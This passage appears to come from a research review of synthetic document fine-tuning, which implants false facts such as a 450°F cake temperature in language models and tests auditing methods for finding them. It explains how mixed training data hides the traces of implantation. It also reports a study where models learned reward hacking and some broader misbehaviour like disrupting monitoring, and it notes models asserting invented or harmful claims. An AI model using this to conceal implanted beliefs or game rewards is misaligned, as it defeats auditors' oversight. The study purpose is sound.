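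2. *Subtract and average.* For text *i*, let *h*ᵢ be the original model's activation vector and *h*′ᵢ the fine-tuned model's. The average difference over *N* texts is δ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*h*′ᵢ − *h*ᵢ). Changes that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out, leaving the shift that the fine-tuned model adds whatever it is reading.
3. *Decode the difference into words.* One tool, the logit lens, treats δ as if it came from the last layer and reads off which tokens it favours. Another, Patchscope, uses a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating words, inserts δ where the next word's activation would go, and records what the model repeats.
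4. *Steer with it.* The experimenter adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests. This exaggerates the shift, and the answers start to resemble the training documents.

For a prompted copy whose prompt has been removed, δ is exactly zero, because both models have the same weights.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method works on a much larger collection of 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of them with implanted false facts, built from seven models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Minder and colleagues averaged the activation differences across 10,000 web texts, using only the first five tokens of each, which are usually too few to establish a subject. At the most revealing position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 decoded words were relevant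 to the fine-tuning.

The cake claim was one of the false facts, and the top word decoded from a small Gemma model trained on it was "Culinary". When steered and asked for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, that model began writing about a cake-baking method.

To avoid relying on their own reading of such clues, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent could also send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

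Details were harder to recover. The agent with the activation clues earned at least four points out of five for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent. On the cake model, the agent with the clues earned three points for a description that mentioned technical culinary instruction and "thermal techniques". So the activation difference reliably reveals the subject, but is less reliable for identifying the specific claim. Knowing the subject may be enough, since an auditor who knows it is baking can open a fresh conversation and ask about oven temperatures.

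The comparison doesn't need the model's immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues also subtracted the activations of the base model, the version from before chat training. Although that difference includes everything chat training changed, the agent did about as well as it had with the immediate predecessor.

They suspected that the shift was a form of overfitting, and tested this by removing it. For each activation, they replaced only the part lying along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

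*h*\* = *Ph* + (*I* − *P*)*h*′, with *P* = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

Here *P* picks out the component along δ, and *I* is the identity matrix. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The third, Gemma, had changed so much during fine-tuning that replacing its activations along almost any direction did some harm, so its result on web text is hard to interpret. In the other two, at least, the shift behaved like a constant bias toward expecting text about the implanted subject, which improved predictions on the fine-tuning documents and made them slightly worse on other text.

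A simpler comparison uses only the models' outputs. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe combining the scores that the two models give each possible next token:

score = *s*′ + α(*s*′ − *s*)

where *s* comes from the original model, *s*′ from the fine-tuned one, and α sets the exaggeration. They hoped to train only briefly and then amplify the result. It had some effect, though too little to justify running two models at once. An auditor could use the same sum for a different purpose, to make a faint habit of mentioning cakes easier to notice.

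Researchers can also compare the weights directly. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) aim to describe in ordinary language how two sets of weights differ, because the training data that would explain the difference is often secret or too large to read.

### Where the model recalls a new fact

Activation differences reveal the subject of the training but not where the new fact enters an answer. A common way to look for this is *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The copied vector replaces everything that earlier layers and tokens had contributed, so if the answer changes, the experimenter can't tell whether the patched part of the model retrieved the fact or just passed it along.

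Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, leave the activations alone and swap the weights instead. For each component *c* of the model (a particular matrix in a particular layer) and each token position *t*, a switch γ determines which version does the processing:

θ*c*(*t*) = the original weights if γ*c*(*t*) = 0, and the fine-tuned weights if γ*c*(*t*) = 1

One could give the model the unfinished sentence "Professional bakers bake sponge cakes at", using the fine-tuned weights only while it reads "sponge cakes" and the original weights for every other word. If the model still continues with 450°F, the fine-tuned weights must have added the temperature while the model was processing "sponge cakes".

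Nief and colleagues tested this on film casts. They generated three datasets, two with invented films and one with real films, each containing 1,000 film-and-cast combinations. They then fine-tuned four fairly small models on about 10,000 short articles and question-and-answer pairs per dataset. An answer counted as correct if the right actor's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

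Fine-tuned weights mattered in two places. At the first actor's name, the weights could add the new information to the activations for use at later tokens. At the last token before the answer, the weights could retrieve the information. Nief and colleagues call the first mechanism *enrichment* and the second *recall*. In some models and sentences, either was enough by itself. Using fine-tuned weights in both places nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere except those two places brought accuracy close to zero.

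In Gemma and Llama, the recall route depended heavily on the feedforward networks in the last quarter of the model. These networks process each token separately. The route also depended on the matrix that passes on the results of attention, the step in which a token takes in information from earlier tokens.

The experiment closest to the cake claim used real films with their casts shuffled, so that the new facts contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. The results were similar. They also held when Gemma was trained on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, plus rewritten versions of those articles, though each route was weaker on its own.

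Questions about these facts all take a single step to answer, and the score depends only on the next token. A model that accepts 450°F and one that merely recites it could both retrieve it through the same two places. Grafting gives stronger evidence of storage than the fresh-conversation test because it ties the answer to particular changed weights, but it doesn't show whether the model accepts what is stored.

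### When invented things start to seem real

Fine-tuning on one falsehood can also affect how a model treats things the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger measured this with a test from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter and colleagues, 2026). That paper mainly proposes training the version of the model from before chat training on the synthetic documents, then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished chat model. Standard SDF trains the chat model directly.

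The test asks whether a named thing is real or fictional and supplies the beginning of the answer, "It is". The experimenter then reads the probabilities of the next word and calculates

*p*(*e*) = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)]

for each entity *e*, averaging over three wordings and three system prompts. *Reality separation* is the average *p*(*e*) for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so perfect discrimination would score 1. Each fictional item has a real partner of the same kind. The invented mineral orrenite, for example, goes with olivine. A second set uses famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, paired with Eton College.

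Sutradhar and Roger applied the test to Qwen3-8B and to 25 copies of it, each fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a different false fact.

| Fictional items | Model | Average *p*, real items | Average *p*, fictional items | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | After single-fact SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Famous fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
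| Famous fiction | After single-fact SDF | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |

On the invented set, the fine-tuned models' whole loss came from accepting made-up names as real. They did not start to doubt real things. Famous fiction was much less affected, presumably because the models' training data included enough about Hogwarts to identify it but nothing similar about orrenite. Training on documents that confidently describe nonexistent things may teach a model to treat unfamiliar names as real by default.

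An auditor could run this test without knowing what the implanted fact was, but would need the original model's score for comparison. The 0.343 is an average over 25 models, so a single model could give a less obvious result. A poor score would suggest this kind of training but would not show whether the implanted fact was about cakes or something else.

The result also complicates other tests of the cake claim, because a model that has become more accepting in general may defend 450°F partly for that reason. The copy trained on false documents about Roman concrete can serve as the control.

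### Varied training data hides the traces

Salience and activation differences depend on how narrow the training was. When nearly every training document is about cakes, a constant bias toward cakes helps the model predict the next word. Adding ordinary web text to the training data discourages this bias, because most of that text has nothing to do with baking. Training with the masked prefix DOCTAG teaches the model to associate the bias with the prefix instead of applying it everywhere.

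Slocum and colleagues found that adding an equal number of web documents reduced uninvited mentions. Adding the prefix as well reduced them further, and the models could then almost never name the implanted fact when told about their fine-tuning, but they still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. Penalising the model for departing from the original's predictions on ordinary text also helped, but less than the prefix did, and only when the penalty was very heavy.

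The internal traces also fade. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added different amounts of web text. Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones weakened the traces significantly. With equal numbers, the agent's average grade no longer rose above two out of five in any setting. A small Llama model lost its traces almost immediately, but its belief in the false facts weakened as well. In the Qwen and Gemma models, belief weakened considerably less. A model can therefore retain much of an implanted fact after its readable trace has largely disappeared, so finding no trace with activation differencing is poor evidence that nobody implanted anything.

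The web text probably has to be mixed in from the start of training. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a forum post about the same research, argues that even the first batch of cake documents would push the model towards the constant bias, and that mixing web text into that batch would make the push much weaker.

Minder and colleagues also examined ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and found minimal traces or none. Models adapted to a broader field fell in between. Facts that a model picks up during its normal development may therefore not be as easy to detect as facts implanted by the simplest form of SDF.

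The hardest case would be one where a developer had scattered the cake documents through the original pretraining data. There would be no earlier version without the claim to compare the model with, and the rest of the data would largely prevent a constant bias towards baking. The model would still answer 450°F in a fresh conversation, just as it would repeat any other mistake it had learned in pretraining.

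## Direct questions and related tasks

A fresh conversation can show that 450°F comes from changed weights, but it shows little about how the model uses the number. The next tests restore the prompted copy's prompt and give both copies direct questions about cakes, as well as tasks in which the oven temperature matters but is not the subject.

### Three ways to ask

Slocum and colleagues use three formats for direct questions, all taken from Wang and colleagues:

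- *Open-ended questions.* The model might have to say how a professional would bake a sponge cake. A second model, acting as judge, decides whether the answer fits the false account or the true one.
- *Forced choice.* The model picks between two options, 350°F and 450°F.
- *Context comparison.* The model reads two full universe contexts, one for each temperature, and reasons about which is more likely to be true.

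The formats differ in how strongly they remind the model of the truth. An open-ended question need not mention 350°F, a forced choice lists it as an option, and a context comparison also includes the supporting detail.

Wang and colleagues' four-option questions are an easier test because they omit the correct answer, so even a model that still favours 350°F has to choose a wrong answer.

Slocum and colleagues also translated their open-ended questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Although all their training documents were in English, the implanted copies followed the false facts as often in these languages as in English, so they had learned more than a set of English phrases. But the prompted copies did equally well.

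### Using the fact without being asked for it

Reciting a temperature is easy, so Slocum and colleagues added three tests of whether a model uses the fact:

- *Downstream tasks* give the model a job that involves the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a sample recipe. The instructions list tools and realistic requirements.
- *Causal implications* are questions about a consequence of the fact that never state the fact. One asks about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries.
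- *Fermi estimates* are rough calculations of an unfamiliar quantity from several guessed ones. One asks for a bakery's maintenance budget, which oven temperature affects only indirectly.

They ran these tests on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts, implanted one at a time. Nine of the facts were egregious, and the other three plausibility categories had five each. For each fact, they compared the original model, a copy given the best of 20 persuasive system prompts, a copy edited with AlphaEdit, and a copy trained on synthetic documents.

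In the downstream tasks, the prompted and fine-tuned copies both used the false fact consistently unless it was egregious, like the cake claim. Some facts even affected answers on distant topics. For example, models with the false law of gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The edited copies mostly failed to use the false facts in these tasks.

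A model can give nearly the same answer whether a false belief was implanted by fine-tuning or supplied in its prompt. Slocum and colleagues used the false fact that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, and asked whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology and neuroscience. The implanted and prompted copies both recommended the courses, under the same five headings in the same order, and cited the same invented researcher and the same hedge fund with a 23% improvement in its predictions. Much of the wording was identical. The edited copy suggested balancing psychology with traditional methods and did not mention the false fact.

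These tests measure whether a model can reason from a claim, which does not require accepting it. A physics student told to ignore friction can work out where a ball will land without believing that friction doesn't exist. A model with 450°F in its prompt can likewise work out that ovens will wear out sooner. Its use of the number for the smart oven has an even simpler explanation, since a programmer normally follows the client's specification.

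The judge cannot correct for this, because it does not receive the system prompt. For downstream tasks, it is instructed to look for "genuine knowledge" that the model could not have inferred from the task, but it receives only the two accounts, the question and the answer. Details that a prompted copy has taken from its prompt will therefore look like knowledge.

The tests can still expose a shallow edit. If a model gives 450°F when asked directly but never uses that figure in related tasks, the belief is incomplete, whether it came from fine-tuning or from context.

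Studies also differ in how many reasoning steps separate the question from the fact. Sutradhar and Roger reran the three tests on 25 facts, with six or eight questions per fact in each test. One false fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one Fermi question asked for the elevation of Canada's capital in metres. Answering that takes far fewer steps than estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Another question asked for a number of years "based on this account", which openly invites the model to reason from whatever is in its prompt.

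### How scoring changes the result

Many answers don't clearly fit either account, and the belief rate depends on how a study counts them. Suppose *F* answers follow the false fact, *T* follow the true one and *U* are unclear. Slocum and colleagues drop the unclear answers and report *F*/(*F* + *T*). Sutradhar and Roger keep them in the total and report *F*/(*F* + *T* + *U*). They also exclude from *F* any answers that name the prompt as their source. The made-up figures below show how dropping or keeping the unclear answers changes the rate.

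| | False | True | Unclear | Rate if unclear answers are dropped | Rate if they count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| Copy B | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% | 45% |

For copy A, the choice of method alone changes the result by 15 points. Copy B gives the false answer less often and an unclear answer twice as often, but the two copies score the same if unclear answers are dropped. Publishing all three counts would let readers calculate either rate.

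The tests also differ in which answers count as unclear. Suppose an answer about commercial bakeries never gives a temperature. In the causal-implications test, Slocum and colleagues instruct their judge to count it as following the *true* account, because a model that had never encountered a surprising falsehood would not mention it. In the Fermi test, an answer with the same omission counts as unclear and is dropped. If 30 of 100 answers mentioned 450°F, 10 mentioned 350°F and 60 gave no relevant details, the belief rate would be 30% under the first rule and 75% under the second. A higher score on Fermi estimates than on causal implications is therefore no evidence that the belief generalizes further.

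Refusals also complicate the results for events after the model's knowledge cutoff (AKC facts). Even the original model scores high on these, since it tends to find the false versions more plausible. On open-ended questions about them, the original model declined to answer about 50% of the time, saying that the event was too recent, while the fine-tuned models declined about 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues calculate the rate only from the answers given. Two models with the same rate could therefore differ greatly in how often they assert the falsehood, and part of the effect of training may be a greater willingness to answer.

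### Pretending gets full marks

In an independent replication of Wang and colleagues' work, a researcher used the prompted copy to check the tests themselves. The researcher argued that a sentence in a system prompt presumably does not give a model a real belief, so any test that the prompted copy passes has produced a false positive.

The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey going bad, and wrote about 50 questions for each of four direct tests. With only the false claim in its system prompt, the original model did poorly on everything except the multiple-choice questions that left out the correct answer. Adding ten worked examples to its context improved its scores a lot, provided that the examples were absurd. Each paired a false system prompt with an answer that went along with it, and one said that Alexis de Tocqueville was the first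 US president. With these examples, the prompted model beat the fine-tuned one on all four tests. The original model scored 100% on all four when it was simply told to pretend that the claim was true.

This is strong evidence that high scores on direct questions don't prove belief. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned model was also pretending, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and scrutiny did lower the scores of Slocum and colleagues' own pretending model.

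The researcher then looked for questions where agreeing with a false fact would endanger the user. Chat models are trained not to harm users, so a model that is only pretending to believe the fact might stop. The new false fact was that bleach works as a sports drink, and the questions came from imaginary users who were about to drink it undiluted. The researcher expected only the fine-tuned model to go along with them, but the results did not follow that pattern.

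One possible reason is that fine-tuning had not implanted the bleach claim, since the model also scored low on some ordinary questions about it. Another researcher suggested teaching a fact that is harmless by itself and dangerous only in combination with something else. With the cake claim, for example, a user might ask whether a mould that gives off fumes above 400°F is safe for an ordinary sponge cake. A weakness of the test is that harm does not reliably make a model stop pretending. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave harmful answers in a role-play scenario even when its prompt marked the scenario as fiction.

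A related experiment did find a difference between training and context. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* used claims of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". When the model was trained on synthetic documents containing the claim, it acted to a moderate extent as if X were true, but much less so when this would harm the user. When the claim was in the context instead, the model did not adopt X at all. These results suggest that a prompt saying Qwen3 wrongly believes 450°F is the right oven temperature would not change its recipes, while training on documents that say the same might. The method requires training a model on specially worded documents, so it cannot show how an existing model acquired a belief.

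### Do neighbouring beliefs move?

If a model has come to believe the cake claim, its beliefs about related statements should also shift, but not its beliefs about unrelated ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests this on two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. A truth probe uses each model's activations to score every statement between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For each false fact, the test includes 20 statements that the fact should make more likely, 20 negations of these, and 20 unrelated statements as controls. The table gives the average change in score after fine-tuning.

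| False fact | Model | The fact itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cake-baking advice | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet found in 2024 | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematical results vary by location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, scores for related statements rose for all three facts, but scores for some unrelated controls changed too, so part of the rise may come from a general disturbance of the model's scores. In the larger model, the controls stayed mostly stable, and scores for related statements rose only for the claim about mathematics. The larger model's score for the cake advice rose substantially, from 0.09 to 0.47, but stayed slightly on the false side. The score for the dwarf planet claim had little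 room to rise because both models already rated it very likely before training.

Training on false facts also blurred the probe's distinction between plain truths and plain falsehoods. In the 8B model, the average gap between them shrank from 0.88 to 0.78 after training on the cake documents, and further after training on the other two sets. Training on travel-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant chats left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood is not the only possible cause. The experiment did not include synthetic documents about *true* facts, which would have been a better control. It also did not test models given the false facts in the prompt, so it cannot show whether that would affect the gap differently.

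Implanted material may spread less widely than Slocum and colleagues' results suggest. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on them changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour in downstream tasks. A model can change its tone on contested subjects like these without learning any particular fact to apply, whereas it can more easily use a fact such as an oven temperature, because a recipe has to include one.

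### A belief that later training ignores

A model can also pass all of these kinds of test and still learn from new experience as if it did not hold the belief. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented *reward hacking* as acceptable. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by ending a program before its tests can run. The trained model expressed the new view when tested with direct questions, downstream tasks and causal implications, and it kept to that view when challenged.

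Jose and Stastny then rewarded models for solving coding problems whose tests were wrong, which taught them to cheat. Models that learn to cheat often start to misbehave more broadly, for example by trying to disrupt monitoring. If the model regarded cheating as acceptable, learning to cheat should not have had this effect. Yet the models trained on the documents were more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without them, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A system prompt that called the cheating acceptable during the coding training did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

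Here the prompt worked and the implanted belief did not, even though the implanted belief had passed the tests. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an existing association between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views that the model did not already associate with it, the models that later learned to cheat took on those views. The belief that failed was a judgement about conduct, and a plain fact like an oven temperature might behave differently, although the cake claim also has to override something the model already knows.

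## Adversarial questioning

Disputing the false 450°F figure may help tell the two cake copies apart better than giving them tasks that involve it. Such tasks do little to separate the copies, because a model can apply the figure without accepting it. The prompted copy still has 350°F in its weights and may return to that answer under pressure. If the implanted copy keeps recommending 450°F under the same pressure, fine-tuning has probably done more than suppress the true answer.

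### How to run the challenges

Slocum and colleagues build their main challenges around the open-ended questions they use to measure ordinary belief, such as how a professional would bake a sponge cake. They score the answers the same way and use the score without any challenge as the baseline.

The simplest challenge is a warning in the system prompt. The experimenter tells the model that it was just fine-tuned on something false, and that it should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", relying on common sense and first principles. The experimenter then asks the baking question as usual. The warning doesn't mention cakes, so the model has to work out what might be wrong.

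In another challenge, the experimenter asks the model to find the error in a text. The experimenter first gets an answer that recommends 450°F and leaves it in the conversation. The experimenter then tells the model that a different model with some false beliefs wrote this answer, and asks it to identify precisely what is false and give a final answer to the original question. In a variant, the experimenter tells the model that it wrote the text itself. The model was moderately more likely to notice the falsehood when the text was attributed to another model.

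In the third challenge, a debate, Slocum and colleagues have a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the fact over four turns. They instruct it to point out contradictions that the fact creates and to persuade the first model that the fact is false. One possible objection to the cake claim is that the crust would burn before the middle sets.

Sutradhar and Roger use a shorter exchange with fixed wording, which they call push-back:

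1. The user states the claim and asks what the model knows about it and whether it is accurate.
2. Whatever the model replies, the user asks if it is sure, says that reliable sources and common knowledge contradict it, and asks it to reconsider.
3. The user reports having checked authoritative references that clearly state the opposite, and tells the model to correct itself.

A judge model receives the false claim, the true fact and the model's answer, and reports which of the two the answer finally endorses, or that it is ambiguous. A conversation counts as held only if the model asserts the false fact in its first reply and still asserts it after both rebuttals. Sutradhar and Roger run eight conversations for each of 25 facts and divide by all 200, including those where the model rejected the claim at once. The score is therefore a product:

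P(held) = P(asserts at first) × P(still asserts after both rebuttals | asserted at first)

A model that accepts the cake claim half the time and never retracts it scores 50%, the same as a model that always accepts the claim but retracts it half the time. Only the second model retracts the claim under pressure, so an experimenter interested in robustness should report the acceptance rate and the retraction rate separately.

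Sutradhar and Roger also ask single questions that take the truth for granted. To challenge the claim that New York City is Canada's Himalayan capital, they ask for the best ferry routes for seeing the skyline from the water. For the cake claim, a user might ask how long a sponge needs at 350°F. A model that believes cakes should be baked at 450°F should object to the question. But it might answer anyway to be helpful, so an answer is weak evidence that the model disbelieves the claim.

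### Which facts survive

Belief in prompted facts broke down under all three of Slocum and colleagues' challenges. The warning substantially lowered the prompted models' belief rate, and in debate these models often abandoned the fact. Belief in implanted facts mostly survived, but how well depended on the facts' plausibility.

Beliefs about subtle facts and events before the knowledge cutoff were the most robust. The warning lowered belief only slightly, and the models usually failed to find the falsehood when asked to criticise a text that contained it. In debates, they often tried to persuade the other model by citing supporting details from the universe context.

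*Events after the knowledge cutoff* also held, but this means less, because the original model already favoured many of the false versions.

Asking the models for a critique substantially reduced their belief in *egregious facts*, including the cake claim. When the models compared full accounts of the true and false worlds, neither prompting nor fine-tuning produced high belief in these facts.

For example, the implanted copy held to the false claim that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, while the prompted copy abandoned it. After the warning, the implanted copy cited "verified information" and said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted copy correctly said that voters had defeated it. When asked to find the error in a text, the implanted copy made a muddled complaint about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked,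 then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted copy identified the false result, gave the amendment's real name and added that 59% had voted against it.

The debates on this fact were less clear-cut. The prompted copy eventually apologised and called its own account "problematic", but never wrote that the amendment had failed. The implanted copy agreed that various points were complex but kept to the false result. However, its opponent argued mainly that a 52–48 vote was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects, a weak argument, since a narrow majority can be enough to pass an amendment. The opponent never gave the real result. A well-informed person who believed the false result would also have had little reason to change their mind.

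Slocum and colleagues found, as Wang and colleagues had, that a model fine-tuned on the false law of gravity gave inconsistent answers. In Newton's law, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², the force between two masses falls with the square of the distance, and the implanted version has *r*³ instead. The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated this law, it correctly marked the law as false. The true law was evidently still in the weights, and a request to look for errors brought it out when a physics problem did not.

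A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F could likewise use that temperature in its own recipes but correct it in someone else's. Whether this inconsistency matters depends on the purpose of the false fact. A safety evaluation that only needs the model to act on the claim could still work, but one in which the model stops to check its assumptions might not.

Slocum and colleagues also tried several milder or more specialised kinds of pressure on the implanted models:

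- *Contradictions with outside facts.* They pointed out well-established facts that could not be true if the implanted claim were. The models usually kept the claim and said something vague about the matter requiring "a nuanced understanding".
- *Distractions.* They surrounded the question with two to ten unrelated but provocative clauses, a method that can defeat shallow fine-tuning. Belief did not fall, which counts against the idea that training had only taught the model to give a set answer to a familiar question.
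- *An explanation of the method.* They pasted a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning into the system prompt of models that already had implanted facts. This did not lower belief either.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that implanted facts held up better than prompted ones in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Models fine-tuned on a single fact scored highest on both the push-back test and the questions that presuppose the truth. In a separate run with 80 facts and four conversations per fact, the original model, given the false fact only in its prompt, maintained it in 0.6% of conversations (about two out of 320).

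That figure may not mean that the original model abandoned the claims under pressure. The first message already asks whether the claim is accurate, so the model could have rejected most of the claims before any rebuttal. Models that Sutradhar and Roger trained to accept facts given in a tag maintained those facts far more often, and also showed fewer internal signs of doubt.

### A model told to pretend

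Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a fact was true. It did poorly at keeping up the pretence when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas models fine-tuned to believe a fact mostly kept asserting it under the same kind of instruction. The fine-tuned models were therefore not simply playing along with their training documents in the way that the prompted model played along with its instructions.

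Slocum and colleagues also compared the models when a false answer would cause real harm. On subtle facts and on events before the knowledge cutoff, the pretending model followed the false version much less often than the models with implanted beliefs did. The experiment with bleach as a sports drink had tested for this difference but did not show it.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, by the researcher who ran the bleach experiment, reports a conflicting result with the warning. The model pretending that honey spoils quickly still scored nearly 100% after being warned that it had just been fine-tuned on something false.

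The wording may explain the difference. The post gives the warning as one sentence about fine-tuning. If that was the whole warning, it didn't cancel the instruction to pretend, whereas Slocum and colleagues' version explicitly asks for what the model actually believes. The different results could also come from the facts used, since the two experiments used different ones and the post tested only one in this comparison. But if wording can determine whether a model stops pretending, the same model could pass one laboratory's test and fail another's.

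The post also considers an objection to using pretence as a control. A model that hasn't been told to pretend will normally give its real view, so a test that pretence can fool may still work on ordinary models. Similarly, a pregnancy test isn't a bad test just because someone can fool it by adding hormones to the sample. The researcher accepts this for ordinary models, but not for research on how to implant beliefs. If a new implantation method worked by getting the model to pretend, these tests would wrongly indicate that it had succeeded.

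The control also covers only pretence that depends on an instruction in the context, and another instruction can overrule that one. If training had taught a model to keep up an act without such an instruction, there would be nothing in the context to overrule, and the model might respond to a warning just as a model that really held the belief would.

### More time to think

A model that answers at once may repeat 450°F without checking it against anything else it knows. Slocum and colleagues therefore implanted facts in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They used six facts: two egregious ones (the cake claim and the claim that reviewers skip code under an "ignore below" comment), two subtle ones, and two events from before the knowledge cutoff. Every version of the test told the model to think critically about the question, how reliable its knowledge was and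 whether anything contradicted it. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

- *Steps.* The prompt asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thinking.
- *Depth.* The prompt described increasingly long and rigorous analysis from first principles.
- *Simulated time.* The prompt asked the model to think aloud for a stated period, from five seconds to a full working day.
- *Budget forcing.* The experimenters fixed the exact number of reasoning tokens. They cut off reasoning that ran over, and if the model tried to stop early, they blocked the token that ends its reasoning, so that it had to continue.

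None of the four consistently reduced belief, and the average effect was negligible. The same held within each of the three plausibility categories. Extra reasoning also had little effect when the model was given the full true and false accounts. Slocum and colleagues stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself beyond that.

In one answer about cakes, Qwen used nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. It considered both temperatures and wrote that 350°F is common advice, but answered 450°F. The true value was therefore still available for the model to choose.

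The models made such open comparisons only occasionally. Slocum and colleagues found that the reasoning switched from favouring one account to favouring the other in 10% of cases or fewer. These reversals mostly went from false to true for egregious facts and from true to false for more plausible ones. So when extra reasoning changed an answer, it may have moved it towards whichever version seemed more plausible to the model, rather than reliably towards the truth.

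Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning gives models little incentive to question firmly held factual beliefs. Such training typically rewards correct answers to set problems, and doubting basic facts seldom helps with those. If that is the explanation, the result depends on this model lacking a habit of questioning its beliefs. A developer could train a later model to check its own knowledge, perhaps to improve its general judgement, and that model might then reject the same implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues also allow that questioning firmly held beliefs could be too specialised a skill for training to reward.

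The choice of facts also limits the result. A model can't derive the right oven temperature, except perhaps from what it has learned about sugar, crusts and heat. It can only compare one learned claim with others. The false law of gravity would have been a harder test of the implanted belief, because a model could refute it with a short calculation. Under an inverse square law, a planet's year grows with distance as *r*^1.5, and under an inverse cube law as *r*². Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last about 12 Earth years under the true law and 27 under the false one. A model that has learned the real figure, 12, can reject the cube law if it does this calculation.

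The model also had nothing to consult during the test. An agent that can run code or search the web can check a claim against something outside its weights, and stronger models can reason usefully for far longer than 1,200 tokens. The experiment shows that a 2025 reasoning model rarely used its own reasoning to reject an implanted fact, but it is weak evidence about what stronger models would do.

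### Does holding firm show belief?

Keeping to 450°F under pressure doesn't show that the implanted copy believes the cake claim, partly because the warning gives the two copies different tasks. The prompted copy's context contains a passage arguing for 450°F, so when an instruction tells it to answer from its own beliefs instead of what it was taught, it can disregard that passage and use the alternative in its weights. The implanted copy has no such passage and has to guess which of the many things it has learned is false, and models trained by the standard recipe can almost never name their implanted fact when asked.

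A person would face the same difference. Someone told to ignore a note on the fridge can do so immediately, but someone told only that one thing they learned last year was false can do very little about it. Their failure to correct the mistake doesn't measure how firmly they believe it. The warning that the model was fine-tuned on something false is also true only of the implanted copy, not the prompted one.

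This unfairness does not account for the whole gap. Slocum and colleagues tried weaker versions of the warning, including one that told the model to scrutinise its knowledge before answering but did not mention fine-tuning or a false belief. This version still lowered belief substantially in prompted models and had little effect on models with implanted beliefs. Adding that some of the models' recent answers had supported a false belief, and then that the models had been fine-tuned on one, reduced belief somewhat further. Putting the instruction in the user's message worked slightly better than putting it in the system prompt, especially for prompted models.

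Instructions dislodge a fact supplied in the prompt more easily than one implanted by fine-tuning, which matters to anyone who wants a false fact to last. But this may be because the claim's source is visible in the context, so the model can set the claim aside, and not because the model believed the claim less while using it.

A model's persistence under challenge can also be a habit of speech. *You can make AI chatbots spout information that's not true*, an article in The Laconia Daily Sun, describes a researcher asking ChatGPT about a reference to Hitler in a scene from the film *Good Will Hunting*. The chatbot described the scene in detail, though no such scene exists. The researcher's group then tested five leading models on invented scenes from films and novels, and found that models may stand by their inventions even when the user challenges them with facts. The models had made up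 these descriptions moments earlier, without being trained on the scenes or given a description in the prompt, so their persistence can't show a belief implanted by training.

A developer could also make a model stubborn on purpose by training it on conversations in which the assistant never retracts an answer. This would probably raise push-back scores for all kinds of claims without integrating any of them better with the rest of the model's knowledge. The content of the replies gives some clue to whether a model is only being stubborn. One of Sutradhar and Roger's models, trained to accept tagged facts, answered both rebuttals by repeating that the statement was accurate and that reputable sources confirmed it. The implanted copy in the Kansas debate at least cited turnout to explain the result.

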